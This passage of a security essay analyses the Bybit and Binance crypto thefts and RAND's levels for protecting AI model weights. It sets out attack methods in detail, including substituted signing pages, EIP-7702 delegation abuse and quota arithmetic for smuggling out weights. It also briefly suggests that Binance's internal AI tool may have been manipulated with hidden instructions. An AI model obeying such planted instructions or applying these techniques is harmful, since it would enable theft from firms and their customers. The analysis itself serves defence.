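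Bybit had hired both firms, and Sygnia's report was interim. But Safe confirmed that the breach began on its side, which it had good reason to deny, so this part of the account is probably right. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had suggested instead that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices, an early guess that the later findings corrected.

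Bybit claimed more than the finding supports. In its press release, Bybit (2025) called itself "100% secure", and CoinDesk's *Bybit and Safe Custody Are at Odds on Who's to Blame* (2025) summarised the review as showing that the exchange had no security vulnerabilities. Searching for signs of a break-in doesn't test whether an approval procedure can catch a false transaction, and Bybit's procedure had just failed to catch one.

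### What Bybit could have checked

The nearest check was the hardware wallet's screen. Some devices can display a message's separate fields under EIP-712, an older Ethereum standard. Rivas and colleagues compared the genuine and substituted messages in this format and found that the destination and the type of operation differed. Bybit's refills were normally plain transfers, so a delegate call should have stood out. But Bybit had made a legitimate and fairly similar delegate call on 14 January, and most of the other fields were strings of digits, so even a signer who read the screen might have approved the message.

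Comparing hashes would have been more reliable. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2025) recommends running a verification script on a separate, secure computer and comparing its hash, byte by byte, with the one on the hardware wallet. A script given the intended refill would have produced a different hash from the one on the device, and a signer could have seen the mismatch without understanding either transaction. Trail of Bits noted that it was partly inferring Bybit's practices from outside, so it could not be sure that Bybit lacked such a check, but if anyone at Bybit did make one, it didn't stop the transfer.

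The Wilson Center suggested previewing each transaction's effects by simulating it before signing. This helps only if the simulation runs somewhere the attacker doesn't control. In October 2024, thieves took $50 million from the lending platform Radiant Capital, even though its engineers had simulated the transactions beforehand. According to the research firm Four Pillars, malware on an engineer's computer intercepted the data, so the screens showed normal transactions while the hardware wallets received different ones.

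Bybit also had automatic monitoring, including a system it called the AI Risk Engine, which inspected suspicious withdrawals. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, Oded Vanunu of the security firm Check Point said that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction obtained by deceiving people with the right privileges may look normal. Yet *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that Check Point's own system flagged the theft as a critical attack in real time. Software could evidently detect that the transaction was unusual, but Check Point's system was monitoring the blockchain, so it could flag the transaction only after it had been validly signed.

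Software of this kind has to run before the last signer approves. Rivas and colleagues found that the attackers themselves submitted the signed transaction to the network. Safe's contract lets anyone do this, so Bybit could not have held the transaction back for a final review once it had three signatures.

A rule on the blockchain doesn't have this problem, because the wallet applies it after the signatures arrive. Safe offers an optional contract called a guard, which can block transactions that break the owner's rules. The security firm Ackee argued that a properly configured guard could have prevented the loss, but that owners often leave guards unused. Bybit could have used one to forbid delegate calls, or to delay any change to the wallet's rules by a day, which would have given someone time to ask why a refill was changing them.

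### How Safe's and Bybit's critics divided the blame

CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* collected opinions from both sides. Hasu, strategy lead at the Ethereum research firm Flashbots, blamed Bybit. He argued that a custodian should always assume a web interface is compromised, and that Bybit had no excuse for failing to verify a message when moving more than $1 billion. A person familiar with the matter similarly told CoinDesk that the theft could not have happened if Bybit had not blind signed.

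Others focused on Safe. Jameson Lopp, co-founder of the wallet company Casa, said that no engineer should have production keys on their own machine, and that several employees should be involved in releasing code. Mudit Gupta of Polygon Labs asked why one person could change the production website and why nobody was monitoring its files for changes. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought a basic browser feature would have stopped the attack. The feature compares each script with a fingerprint in the web page and blocks any script that doesn't match.

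Rivas and colleagues agreed that fingerprinting would have worked if the attackers could alter only the scripts. But if the attackers could also alter the page that listed the fingerprints, they could have replaced the fingerprints too.

Bybit's choice of supplier also drew criticism. Charles Guillemet of Ledger told the New York Times that Safe's product suited hobbyists better than exchanges with billions in deposits. Guillemet was not neutral, because Ledger sells a competing system to companies, but Zhou largely conceded the point, saying that Bybit should have moved to a better system, according to heise online's *Biggest theft in history*. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* reports, citing the Times, that Bybit kept using Safe even though it knew the product was incompatible with another of its security services. Rahul Rumalla, Safe's chief product officer,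 replied that some of the largest organisations in the sector relied on Safe for their treasuries.

Safe's failures let the attackers change the page, but that was enough to get the transfer approved only because of Bybit's own failures. I find Hasu's argument the stronger of the two for judging a custodian, because Bybit could not inspect the laptops of Safe's engineers but could decide what its own signers had to compare before approving. Bybit also had warnings. Trail of Bits pointed out that the thefts from Radiant and from the Indian exchange WazirX, which lost $230 million in July 2024, had both relied on showing signers one thing while they signed another.

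### Three signatures through one interface

An example with invented numbers shows how much a three-signature rule loses when the signers share a component.

Suppose a wallet has five signers and needs three, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

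or about 0.12%. Now suppose that all five use the same web interface, that the attacker has a 2% chance of compromising it, and that the signers approve whatever it shows. The attacker needs only one of the two routes to work, so the total chance is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99884) ≈ 0.0211. That is about 2.1%, some 18 times higher.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- |
| Three of five signatures, no shared interface | 0.12% |
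| Three of five, one shared interface | 2.1% |
| Four of five, one shared interface | 2.0% |
| Three of five, one shared interface, and a separate check that misses a tenth of false transactions | 0.32% |

Requiring a fourth signature cuts the risk from compromised signers by a factor of almost 40 but hardly changes the total risk, because the fourth signer looks at the same page as the others. A separate check, even an imperfect one, reduces the total risk far more. But if the checking software runs on the same computers as the interface, or takes its data from the same supplier without verifying it, one intrusion may compromise both the interface and the check.

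The 0.12% is also too low for an attacker like Bybit's. Trail of Bits reported that North Korean groups typically approach several employees of a firm at the same time, so the chances of compromising each signer are not independent even without a shared interface. To judge how much protection its multisig rule gives, a custodian should list everything the signers share, such as a website, a model of hardware wallet or an IT administrator with access to all their laptops.

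### Remedies and the evidence that firms adopted them

The most visible remedy is readable signing. Under the ERC-7730 standard, a smart contract's developers write a file describing its functions, and a wallet uses the file to turn raw data into a sentence. In Trail of Bits' example, a list of very large numbers becomes an offer to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 USDC. Ledger proposed the standard in February 2024, a year before the theft. The Ethereum Foundation took over as steward of a public registry of these descriptions and launched the system on 12 May 2026 in an announcement that mentioned Bybit (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*).

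Four Pillars counted 346 descriptions from 44 projects, including Safe, by 7 May 2026, and called this a small fraction of the contracts in active use. Ledger said in May that its wallet and its multisig product for companies already used the system. Its competitor Trezor planned to add it by 30 June, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). This evidence doesn't show how many exchanges require their signers to read the result.

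Readable signing would have helped Bybit only on the hardware wallets' own screens, because the attackers controlled the web page. Four Pillars argued that the attack could have been blocked if a device had stated that the transaction would replace the wallet's rules. That is a little optimistic, because the attackers had written a new contract and were unlikely to have registered an honest description of it. The device would more likely have warned that it could not describe the code. That warning should be reason enough for someone expecting a routine refill to stop, but people who have blind signed for years may be used to seeing it.

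The evidence is better for one independent transaction check. Rivas and colleagues concluded that Safe's server had accepted signatures that did not match the transactions submitted with them, which kept later signers from seeing the substitution. When they tested the server after the theft, it rejected a mismatched proposal. Safe also promised continued monitoring, independent audits and outside services to detect malicious transactions, but these are its own statements.

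Bybit moved most of its funds out of Safe wallets on the day of the theft. Its June 2025 press release, *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security*, reported nine security audits within a month and more than 50 new measures. Bybit did not name the auditors or publish their findings. The cold wallets now use multi-party computation and hardware security modules, which protect keys, but the thieves did not steal any keys. Security experts also supervise each authorisation from beginning to end. This supervision is aimed at the step that failed, and could work well if the supervisors look at data from a separate source.

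Trail of Bits had also recommended dedicated signing computers with limited connectivity, and delays enforced by smart contracts. Bybit's June statement mentions neither. A firm can give its signers separate computers without announcing it, so the omission is weak evidence that Bybit hasn't. Outsiders can check for a delay in a wallet's smart contract, but not in an MPC system.

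## How intruders used Binance's signing service

Bybit's attackers had to get three people to approve a false transaction. The thieves who robbed Binance on 29 October 2026 only had to get their own requests to the signing system, because Binance's hot wallets paid customers automatically. They moved about $6.34 billion, of which Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Binance's initial report, published five days later, is the main source for how they got in (Binance, 2026).

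### From a software download to a deployment credential

In June 2026 a Binance engineer who ran the systems behind the company's wallets searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and clicked on a malicious advert. The engineer, whom Binance calls Engineer A, ended up with an altered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. The security team noticed something odd, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. By then the attackers had learned what A did and who A's colleagues were, and Binance couldn't undo that.

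In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second employee, Software Engineer B, through a legitimate job site where B's profile mentioned Binance. B had a live video interview with a supposed HR representative, who shared a social media account with personal photos to build trust, and then a second interview with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that near the end of the second interview, the interviewer told B to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. Code hidden in the assignment ran during setup, replaced part of a genuine developer tool and connected to the attackers' server. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance's security software did not detect the code and that the attackers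 then removed traces of the break-in.

On 20 October the attackers used B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, through which they compromised the computers of Engineer A and a third employee, Wallet Software Engineer C. On A's computer they found a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that a company can start on its servers. The token let them run their own code among Binance's wallet systems. Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October they logged on to C's computer, deployed a container with A's token and ran the script that began the theft.

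Binance responded sensibly to the June attack, but afterward it knew that someone was interested in a wallet engineer. Four months later, that engineer's computer held a credential that could be used to deploy new code close to the wallets. After the Bybit theft, Jameson Lopp criticized Safe, arguing that no engineer should have production keys on their own machine, and the same criticism applies here. Using a token that expired within minutes, or requiring a second engineer to approve each deployment, might have stopped the attackers at this point. Binance has not said whether it did either.

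Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work. Some attempts will succeed, which is a reason to limit what an attacker can do from such a laptop. Binance reported that it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. If the campaign that succeeded was the 58th, Binance stopped about 98% of them, and a firm facing that many attempts a year at the same rate should expect to miss about one. The count leaves out any attempts that nobody noticed.

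Most of the campaign was familiar, since North Korean groups have used fake interviews and infected downloads for years. The role of the AI in Binance's internal tool is less clear. The attackers may have manipulated the model with hidden instructions, or they may have found a program with access to many engineers' computers, which would have been dangerous even without AI. Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls but did not explain how the tool had failed.

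### The transfers on 29 October

*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the attackers prepared for about 37 hours before the theft. They funded a wallet through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where coins came from, and wrote a smart contract that accepted commands only from them and sent coins wherever they chose. They then rehearsed on three wallets of their own, moving a few dollars each time. The last rehearsal, about four hours before the theft, used the same code they later used on Binance. All of this was publicly visible on the blockchain, but little connected it with Binance at the time.

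| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| From 20:05 | Five hot wallets send 233.46 million XRP; others send about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP |
| Soon afterwards | A hot wallet sends 18,270 bitcoin; the attackers also take 612.7 million USDT on the Tron blockchain |
| 20:20 | The attackers gain control of Binance 14, the exchange's biggest Ethereum hot wallet |
| 20:24 | One transaction takes about 167,000 ether and 63 other kinds of token from Binance 14, worth about $2.53 billion in all |
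| 24 seconds later | A second Ethereum wallet sends 28,000 ether |
| Later that evening | The attackers take 823 million USDC from an account that Binance 14 controls |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, becomes final |
| 00:10 | Binance removes the attackers' control of Binance 14 |

Binance's monitoring raised an internal alert about large transfers early in the theft, after the events in the first row of the table and before the bitcoin left, if Binance's report lists events in order. Greig put the loss before the alert at almost $400 million, so more than nine-tenths of the money left after it. Binance's staff began investigating at once, but most of the theft took about twenty minutes, which is very little time for people to work out what is happening and decide to stop payments at the world's largest exchange. An alert would have had to halt signing automatically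 to save most of the coins.

Published totals differ mainly because prices moved and early counts were incomplete. TRM Labs valued the transfers at $6.36 billion using prices when they happened and $6.23 billion using prices when it reported them, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Binance promised to cover the whole loss itself and reported that it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens by 31 October.

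### How one delegation outlasted the halt on withdrawals

The first transfers were ordinary payments, each with its own signature. Binance 14 held 64 assets, so emptying it that way would have taken at least 64 signatures, and any of them might have drawn attention. The attackers instead used EIP-7702, a feature that Ethereum added in May 2025.

An ordinary Ethereum account has no code and acts only when its key signs a transaction. Under EIP-7702, the owner can sign an authorisation that names a smart contract. Once the network accepts it, the account can run the contract's code as its own, and that code has access to all the account's coins. The feature is meant for conveniences such as combining ten payments into one transaction. The authorisation lasts until the account's key signs another that replaces or cancels it.

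An authorisation must include the account's nonce, a running count of its transactions, and the network ignores any authorisation whose nonce is wrong when it arrives. Binance 14 was constantly sending payments to customers, which kept raising its nonce, so the attackers got the signing service to sign fifty authorisations, for nonces 18,914,775 to 18,914,824, and submitted them together. The one for 18,914,809 matched, and the network ignored the other forty-nine.

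Binance refers to "50 signing transactions", which may mean fifty requests to its signing service. Donnelly and Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* both found a single transaction on the blockchain, carrying fifty authorisations. Binance also describes the attackers' rights over the wallet as "partial", but those rights were broad enough for them to take $2.53 billion and leave exactly one ether.

From then on the attackers did not need Binance to sign anything for Binance 14. They moved its coins by calling their own contract, and the network accepted the transfers because the wallet had validly authorised the contract. Bybit's signers had made a similar mistake, approving a message that moved no coins but handed over control of the wallet. Suspending withdrawals did not protect Binance 14, because the attackers no longer needed withdrawals to take its coins. Binance 14 was also the only account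 allowed to move coins out of a separate USDC account, so the attackers emptied that as well. Meanwhile Binance's own operations kept sending coins to Binance 14.

To end the delegation, Binance had to sign a new authorisation naming the zero address, which means no contract. It did this at 00:10, nearly four hours after the delegation took effect. Binance blamed part of the delay on multiparty computation (MPC). The wallet's key existed only in shares, so nobody could extract the whole key to sign a cancellation quickly, and staff had to develop a special procedure. But the same MPC system had just signed fifty authorisations for the attackers. Binance had probably shut down or stopped trusting the service that could have signed the cancellation, though its report does not say so. An exchange can avoid such a delay by preparing and rehearsing an emergency cancellation, with a signing route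 that doesn't depend on the everyday service.

On 30 October, Binance said that unauthorised outflows had stopped once it paused withdrawals, according to Poireault (2026) in *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist*. In its report of 3 November, Binance acknowledged that the pause had not stopped them all.

### Why keeping the key secret did not help

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted early on 30 October, said that an attacker had submitted unauthorised withdrawals through a "service container" and that there was no evidence of any key leak. Some early analysts thought the thieves had a key. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the security firm Blockaid, describes the attackers as holding a leaked copy of Binance 14's private key. Blockaid's system flagged the theft in under two minutes, and its automated analysis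 attributed the theft to a leaked key within eleven.

The blockchain can't show whether the intruders stole the key or misused the signing service, because the signatures would be identical. There are still reasons to believe Binance's account that the key wasn't stolen. In *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*, TRM Labs also thought the evidence pointed to a compromise of the signing infrastructure. With MPC, no machine held a complete key to copy. Binance also saw no further theft after cancelling the delegation, although someone with the key could have signed a new one immediately. This is only weak evidence, because Binance may have left nothing in the wallet worth taking.

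If Binance is right, MPC kept the key from being assembled, as designed, but the attackers didn't need the whole key. They sent requests to the signing service, the machines holding the shares computed valid signatures, and the service returned them. A hardware security module that accepted requests from the same service would have done the same. Splitting the key into more shares would not have helped unless at least one of the machines independently checked each request and rejected the bad ones.

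### Limits in the application and limits in the signing system

Binance said the attackers initiated transactions "outside the normal withdrawal process". At an exchange, that process usually starts with an application that checks the customer's balance, the daily limit and the destination address, and looks for signs of fraud. If these checks pass, the application requests a signature from the signing service. Even strict checks don't stop someone who sends requests directly to the signing service, because the code that performs them never runs.

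The signing system can instead enforce its own limits. It reads the amount from each transaction before signing, adds it to its own record of what it has already signed, and refuses to sign if the total exceeds a cap. Even an attacker who fully controls the withdrawal application can't take more than the cap.

| What the attacker controls | Limit in the withdrawal application | Limit in the signing system |
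| --- | --- | --- |
| One customer's account | Works | Works |
| The withdrawal application | Fails | Works |
| A program that can send requests to the signing service | Fails | Works |
| The signing system's own code or rules | Fails | Fails |

Suppose a hot wallet holds $2.5 billion and customers never withdraw more than $150 million in an hour (these numbers are invented). The application sends any payment above $5 million to a person for review, but someone with direct access to the signing service can avoid that review and empty the wallet in minutes. If the signing system signs at most $200 million in payments in any hour, a twenty-minute theft takes at most 8% of the wallet, and customers are unlikely to notice the cap on a normal day.

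A cap on amounts would not have been enough at Binance, because an EIP-7702 authorisation has no amount. All fifty authorisations would have counted as zero toward the cap, and the whole wallet would still have been lost. The signing system also needs a list of the kinds of message it may sign, and must refuse everything else. For a wallet that only pays customers, this list could be very short. To check a message against the list, the system needs the full message, not just a hash. With MPC, enough of the machines holding shares must run this check independently that the rest can't sign without them.

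Binance's attackers had a credential for deploying software. If it also let them replace the signing system's code, they could have removed any limit in that code. An independent limit therefore has to run where the people who maintain the withdrawal application cannot change it, for example inside a hardware security module whose rules need approval from a separate team. Otherwise, an attacker could use one stolen credential to defeat the checks in both the application and the signing system.

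These limits also have drawbacks. In a panic, customers may legitimately want to withdraw more than the cap, and some would have to wait. The attackers took coins on ten blockchains, and the signing system needs code to read transactions on each one. Whenever a network adds a type of message, as Ethereum did in May 2025, someone also has to decide how the system should handle it. A system that refuses unknown types by default is safer, though it will sometimes block something the business wants.

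### What Binance has not disclosed

Binance said it would keep some technical details confidential so that other attackers couldn't use them. That is a legitimate reason, but it leaves outsiders without the facts they need to judge the signing service. Binance has not said whether the signing system had its own limits, how large they were, or whether it could distinguish a payment from a delegation. It also has not said how many machines held shares of the key, who administered them, whether a second person had to approve new containers, or how long its staff took to suspend withdrawals after the first alert.

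EIP-7702 does not exist on Bitcoin, so the signing service must have signed the transfers of all 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion by Greig's figure. Any limit it had on bitcoin payments was therefore too high to stop the transfers, or the attackers got round it. Binance also listed "signing policy coverage" among the things it was reviewing, which suggests that it had some rules for what the service could sign, and that they did not cover everything the attackers asked for.

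Most of the fixes Binance has announced address how the attackers got in. It replaced the affected devices, cancelled the engineers' credentials, tightened device controls and scanned employees' computers. It also rebuilt the wallet system and "enhanced wallet-service risk controls". That phrase could refer to an independent signing limit or to better checks in the withdrawal application, which the attackers had bypassed.

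Binance promised that outside security firms would review its findings. Greig reported that Binance had already hired one, while EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reported that it planned to invite experts and had announced no timetable. Until a reviewer publishes something, the account of what happened inside the exchange comes from Binance itself. The review would be most useful if the reviewers tested the new signing system by sending it unauthorised requests.

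### North Korea's denial and the Bitget theft

TRM Labs attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, within a day. It had "high confidence" in the attribution and said several features matched earlier thefts, including Bybit's, according to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Two other analytics firms, Elliptic and Chainalysis, agreed. The three firms rely heavily on the same public ledgers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent investigations would provide. The FBI and other US agencies also blamed TraderTraitor that weekend.

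Kim Yo Jong, a senior North Korean official and the sister of the country's leader, denied any role and called the accusation "absurd". ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026) reported that North Korea also dismissed the US announcement as "a trite provocation". The denial includes no other explanation of the evidence, and the attribution is probably right.

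The thieves moved quickly to hide the money. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, with funds going to a new wallet every 25 seconds. The FBI saw the thieves converting most of the money into ether. Donnelly estimated that they held $3.33 billion across all currencies in assets that nobody can freeze, more than TRM's estimate for bitcoin and ether alone.

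About five weeks before the Binance theft, in September 2026, Bitget lost $387 million in a theft that Donnelly also attributes to North Korea and says happened "the same way". Donnelly gives no technical details, so it is unclear whether Bitget's attackers also went through a signing service or used EIP-7702. If they did, other exchanges had those five weeks to test whether their own signing systems would reject such a request.

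## What RAND's 2024 report said about protecting weights

Bybit's attackers found an easier way to the coins than copying a private key, and by Binance's account, its attackers did too. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) looked for the equivalent routes to model weights and proposed five levels of defence against them. RAND wanted AI developers and policymakers to mean the same thing when they discussed how secure a model was.

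### The interviews

RAND interviewed 32 people, according to the report's methods chapter (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and four more had previously worked at one. The rest were six security specialists from national security agencies, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The team also drew on academic papers, government documents, security firms' reports and news coverage.

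RAND used these sources to define the attackers, list their methods, estimate how often each method would work, and assign defences to levels. The experts debated the estimates in person at workshops. RAND tried to reconcile their views, but warned that not every expert supported every conclusion.

### Five classes of attacker

Each class of operational capacity describes a single operation that is at most roughly as capable as the one in the table.

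| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access | Hobbyists; experts attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups pursuing minor targets |
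| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies |
| OC3, insiders | Someone inside the organisation with far less money and expertise | Much lower | Significant access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
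| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise, working for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do anything an OC3 operation can. RAND estimated that the top countries could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The budgets cover only the operation itself, so a state with existing tools and access can do much more with $10 million than a criminal group that has to build everything first.

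OC3 includes both outside criminals and employees. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A developer that can stop a famous ransomware gang but not its own researchers therefore falls short of SL3.

### 38 attack vectors and their scores

RAND compiled 38 "attack vectors", or methods that could help someone steal weights. It included a method if it found evidence of successful use against real systems, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

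| Category | Vectors | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks a security update |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Forging a login certificate |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Working out weights from a model's answers |
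| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Infecting an offline computer through a USB stick |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with code that the developer will use |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Most of these attacks are familiar to security staff, and some are cheap. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. Intruders at the password company LastPass started by exploiting media software on an employee's home computer. The software lacked an update released more than two years earlier. The thieves who stole customer data from the retailer Target first broke into a company that serviced its heating and air conditioning.

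Experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means one operation has up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with widely available defences. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

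| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Backdoors in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The fake job interview at Binance was social engineering, which the experts expected to work more than 80% of the time for a well-organised criminal group. The bribery score probably jumps at OC3 partly because that class includes insiders, since RAND scored each class on each attack by the member most capable of it.

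### What each security level requires

RAND defined SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart the matching class of attacker, or most of its operations. It defined SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. Each level's benchmark lists the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum, including everything from the levels below. The table gives the measures that matter most for protecting weights.

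| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of weights | Mostly in cloud data centres, with best-effort encryption | On servers, never laptops; all copies meet the same rules | In a few central locations; staff can't add more | In physically separate setups | In a fully isolated network or devices similar to HSMs |
| Staff access | Relevant groups, with multifactor login | The whole relevant development team, with physical security keys | No more than 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | No one or two people can physically reach the weights without further approval | Nobody works on the system alone |
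| Permitted interfaces | No special rule | Logs of all sensitive use | Only interfaces that make copying difficult | Specialised hardware that accepts simple requests | Outside connections to the isolated network only for critical production uses |
| Hardware | Modern computers that resist malicious code | Encrypted disks; all network devices tracked | Dedicated machines from reviewed suppliers | Confidential computing; hardware caps on output | Formal verification of critical parts |
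| Suppliers | Reputation check for important software | Security review of every new supplier | As secure as the developer if they could reach sensitive material | Only approved applications; vetted investors | Software and hardware made in-house or from exceptionally trusted sources |
| Insiders | Basic security training | Outside the threat model | Background checks; screening every six months for people with access | Programme comparable to the one for US nuclear weapons staff | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for key people |
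| Independent security layers | None specified | None specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL1 reliably stops only trivial attackers. SL2 is mostly standard good practice, applied everywhere. Under SL2, researchers may still copy weights to another server as long as they protect the copy. RAND considered insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

At SL3, employees lose the ability to read the weights freely. RAND offered three ways for them to keep working:

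- They can use approved functions that do not reveal the weights. A customer-facing service can accept text and return text, for example. A function that returns one chosen weight would be unsafe, because someone could call it repeatedly until they had them all.
- They can run any code they like in an environment with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time.
- They can work freely on a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where security prevents anyone from carrying storage devices in or out.

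RAND recommended allowing at most 100 people to use the egress-limited environment, 50 to use the isolated one, and 20 to make copies. It also recommended requiring two people to approve any change to sensitive code and a security review before any sensitive action. Its proposed insider programme would train staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cited a US Defense Department study of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of them, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

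The benchmark also requires two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Two products that rely on the same administrator's account would count as one layer. Bybit's three signers had a similar weakness because they all relied on one web page.

### Egress limits in practice

RAND's example of an egress limit at SL3 is less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or under 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggested a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If everyone used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, so the overall cap would have to override the individual quotas for a model of that size.

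A thief can also use an imperfect copy. Models can perform decently with only four bits per weight, so a one-terabyte model that uses 16 bits shrinks to 250 gigabytes. One researcher allowed a gigabyte a month would need almost 21 years to take that much, but an attacker controlling all 50 accounts would need five months. RAND advised setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

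At SL4, the cap covers every network connection, and hardware enforces it, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND's example is a cap of 5% of the weights' size per year, or 50 gigabytes for each protected setup holding a one-terabyte model. If an average answer is two kilobytes, that setup can return 25 million answers a year, less than one per second. A company could run many setups, but the low limit on each helps explain the "heated debate" among RAND's experts. Some thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

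SL4 also includes confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and releases it only to approved code. RAND wanted that code to return only a model's answers. It also wanted the hardware to protect against people with physical access to the chips, which the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not do.

SL5 allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network in any form. For a model smaller than 12 terabytes, that is more than the 5% a year that SL4 allows, but SL4's cap on network connections still applies, and several people must approve anything that leaves. Isolation is also hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that classified networks with no internet connection still had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

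For models that customers use, RAND preferred new devices modelled on hardware security modules. Each device would store the weights and run the model, but have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no existing example and left many design questions open. It asked for an enclosure that meets Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels, so engineers could not meet this part of the benchmark as written.

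### What RAND reported about AI developers in 2024

RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 are recommendations for SL3, and they were controversial. Some experts said weights could not be secure unless the number of people who could read them fell to something like the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND did not rate any company, describe a named developer's current defences, or report how many people could read weights at any developer.

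Developers' public commitments also left unclear how many people could access the weights. Meta, for example, had promised to limit access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

RAND's most direct finding about practice comes with its list of urgent priorities, which it said frontier AI organisations had "not yet comprehensively implemented":

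1. Write a security plan, based on a comprehensive view of possible attackers, for preventing theft of the weights.
2. Keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access.
3. Reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights.
4. Make it harder to extract weights through the interfaces that people use to work with the model.
5. Set up insider threat programmes.
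6. Invest in several layers of defence, so that one can fail without exposing the weights.
7. Hire advanced outside testers who can realistically imitate the relevant attackers.
8. Use confidential computing to protect weights while the model runs.

RAND thought that developers could achieve most of these within about a year if they prioritized them, and singled out confidential computing as harder than the rest. The finding is vague, because it would be true if every developer lacked all eight or if each had most of them with a few gaps. But it does show that people with inside knowledge thought basic work remained, including the plan itself.

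The report also said that many workflows, including those that used popular software for debugging models and studying how they work, gave users full access to weights and so broke the SL3 rules. Developers had begun publishing policies that tied security to a model's capabilities, but the policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Core machine-learning software was less secure than most software engineers were used to. For example, attackers had exploited flaws in Ray, a program that many leading AI companies used, to reach sensitive data and compromise models.

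However, many of the experts understood that organisations had already adopted many of the recommended measures, especially those from the lower levels. This referred to organisations in general, so it does not show that any particular AI developer had reached SL1 or SL2. All these observations describe the situation in 2024.

### How soon developers could reach SL5

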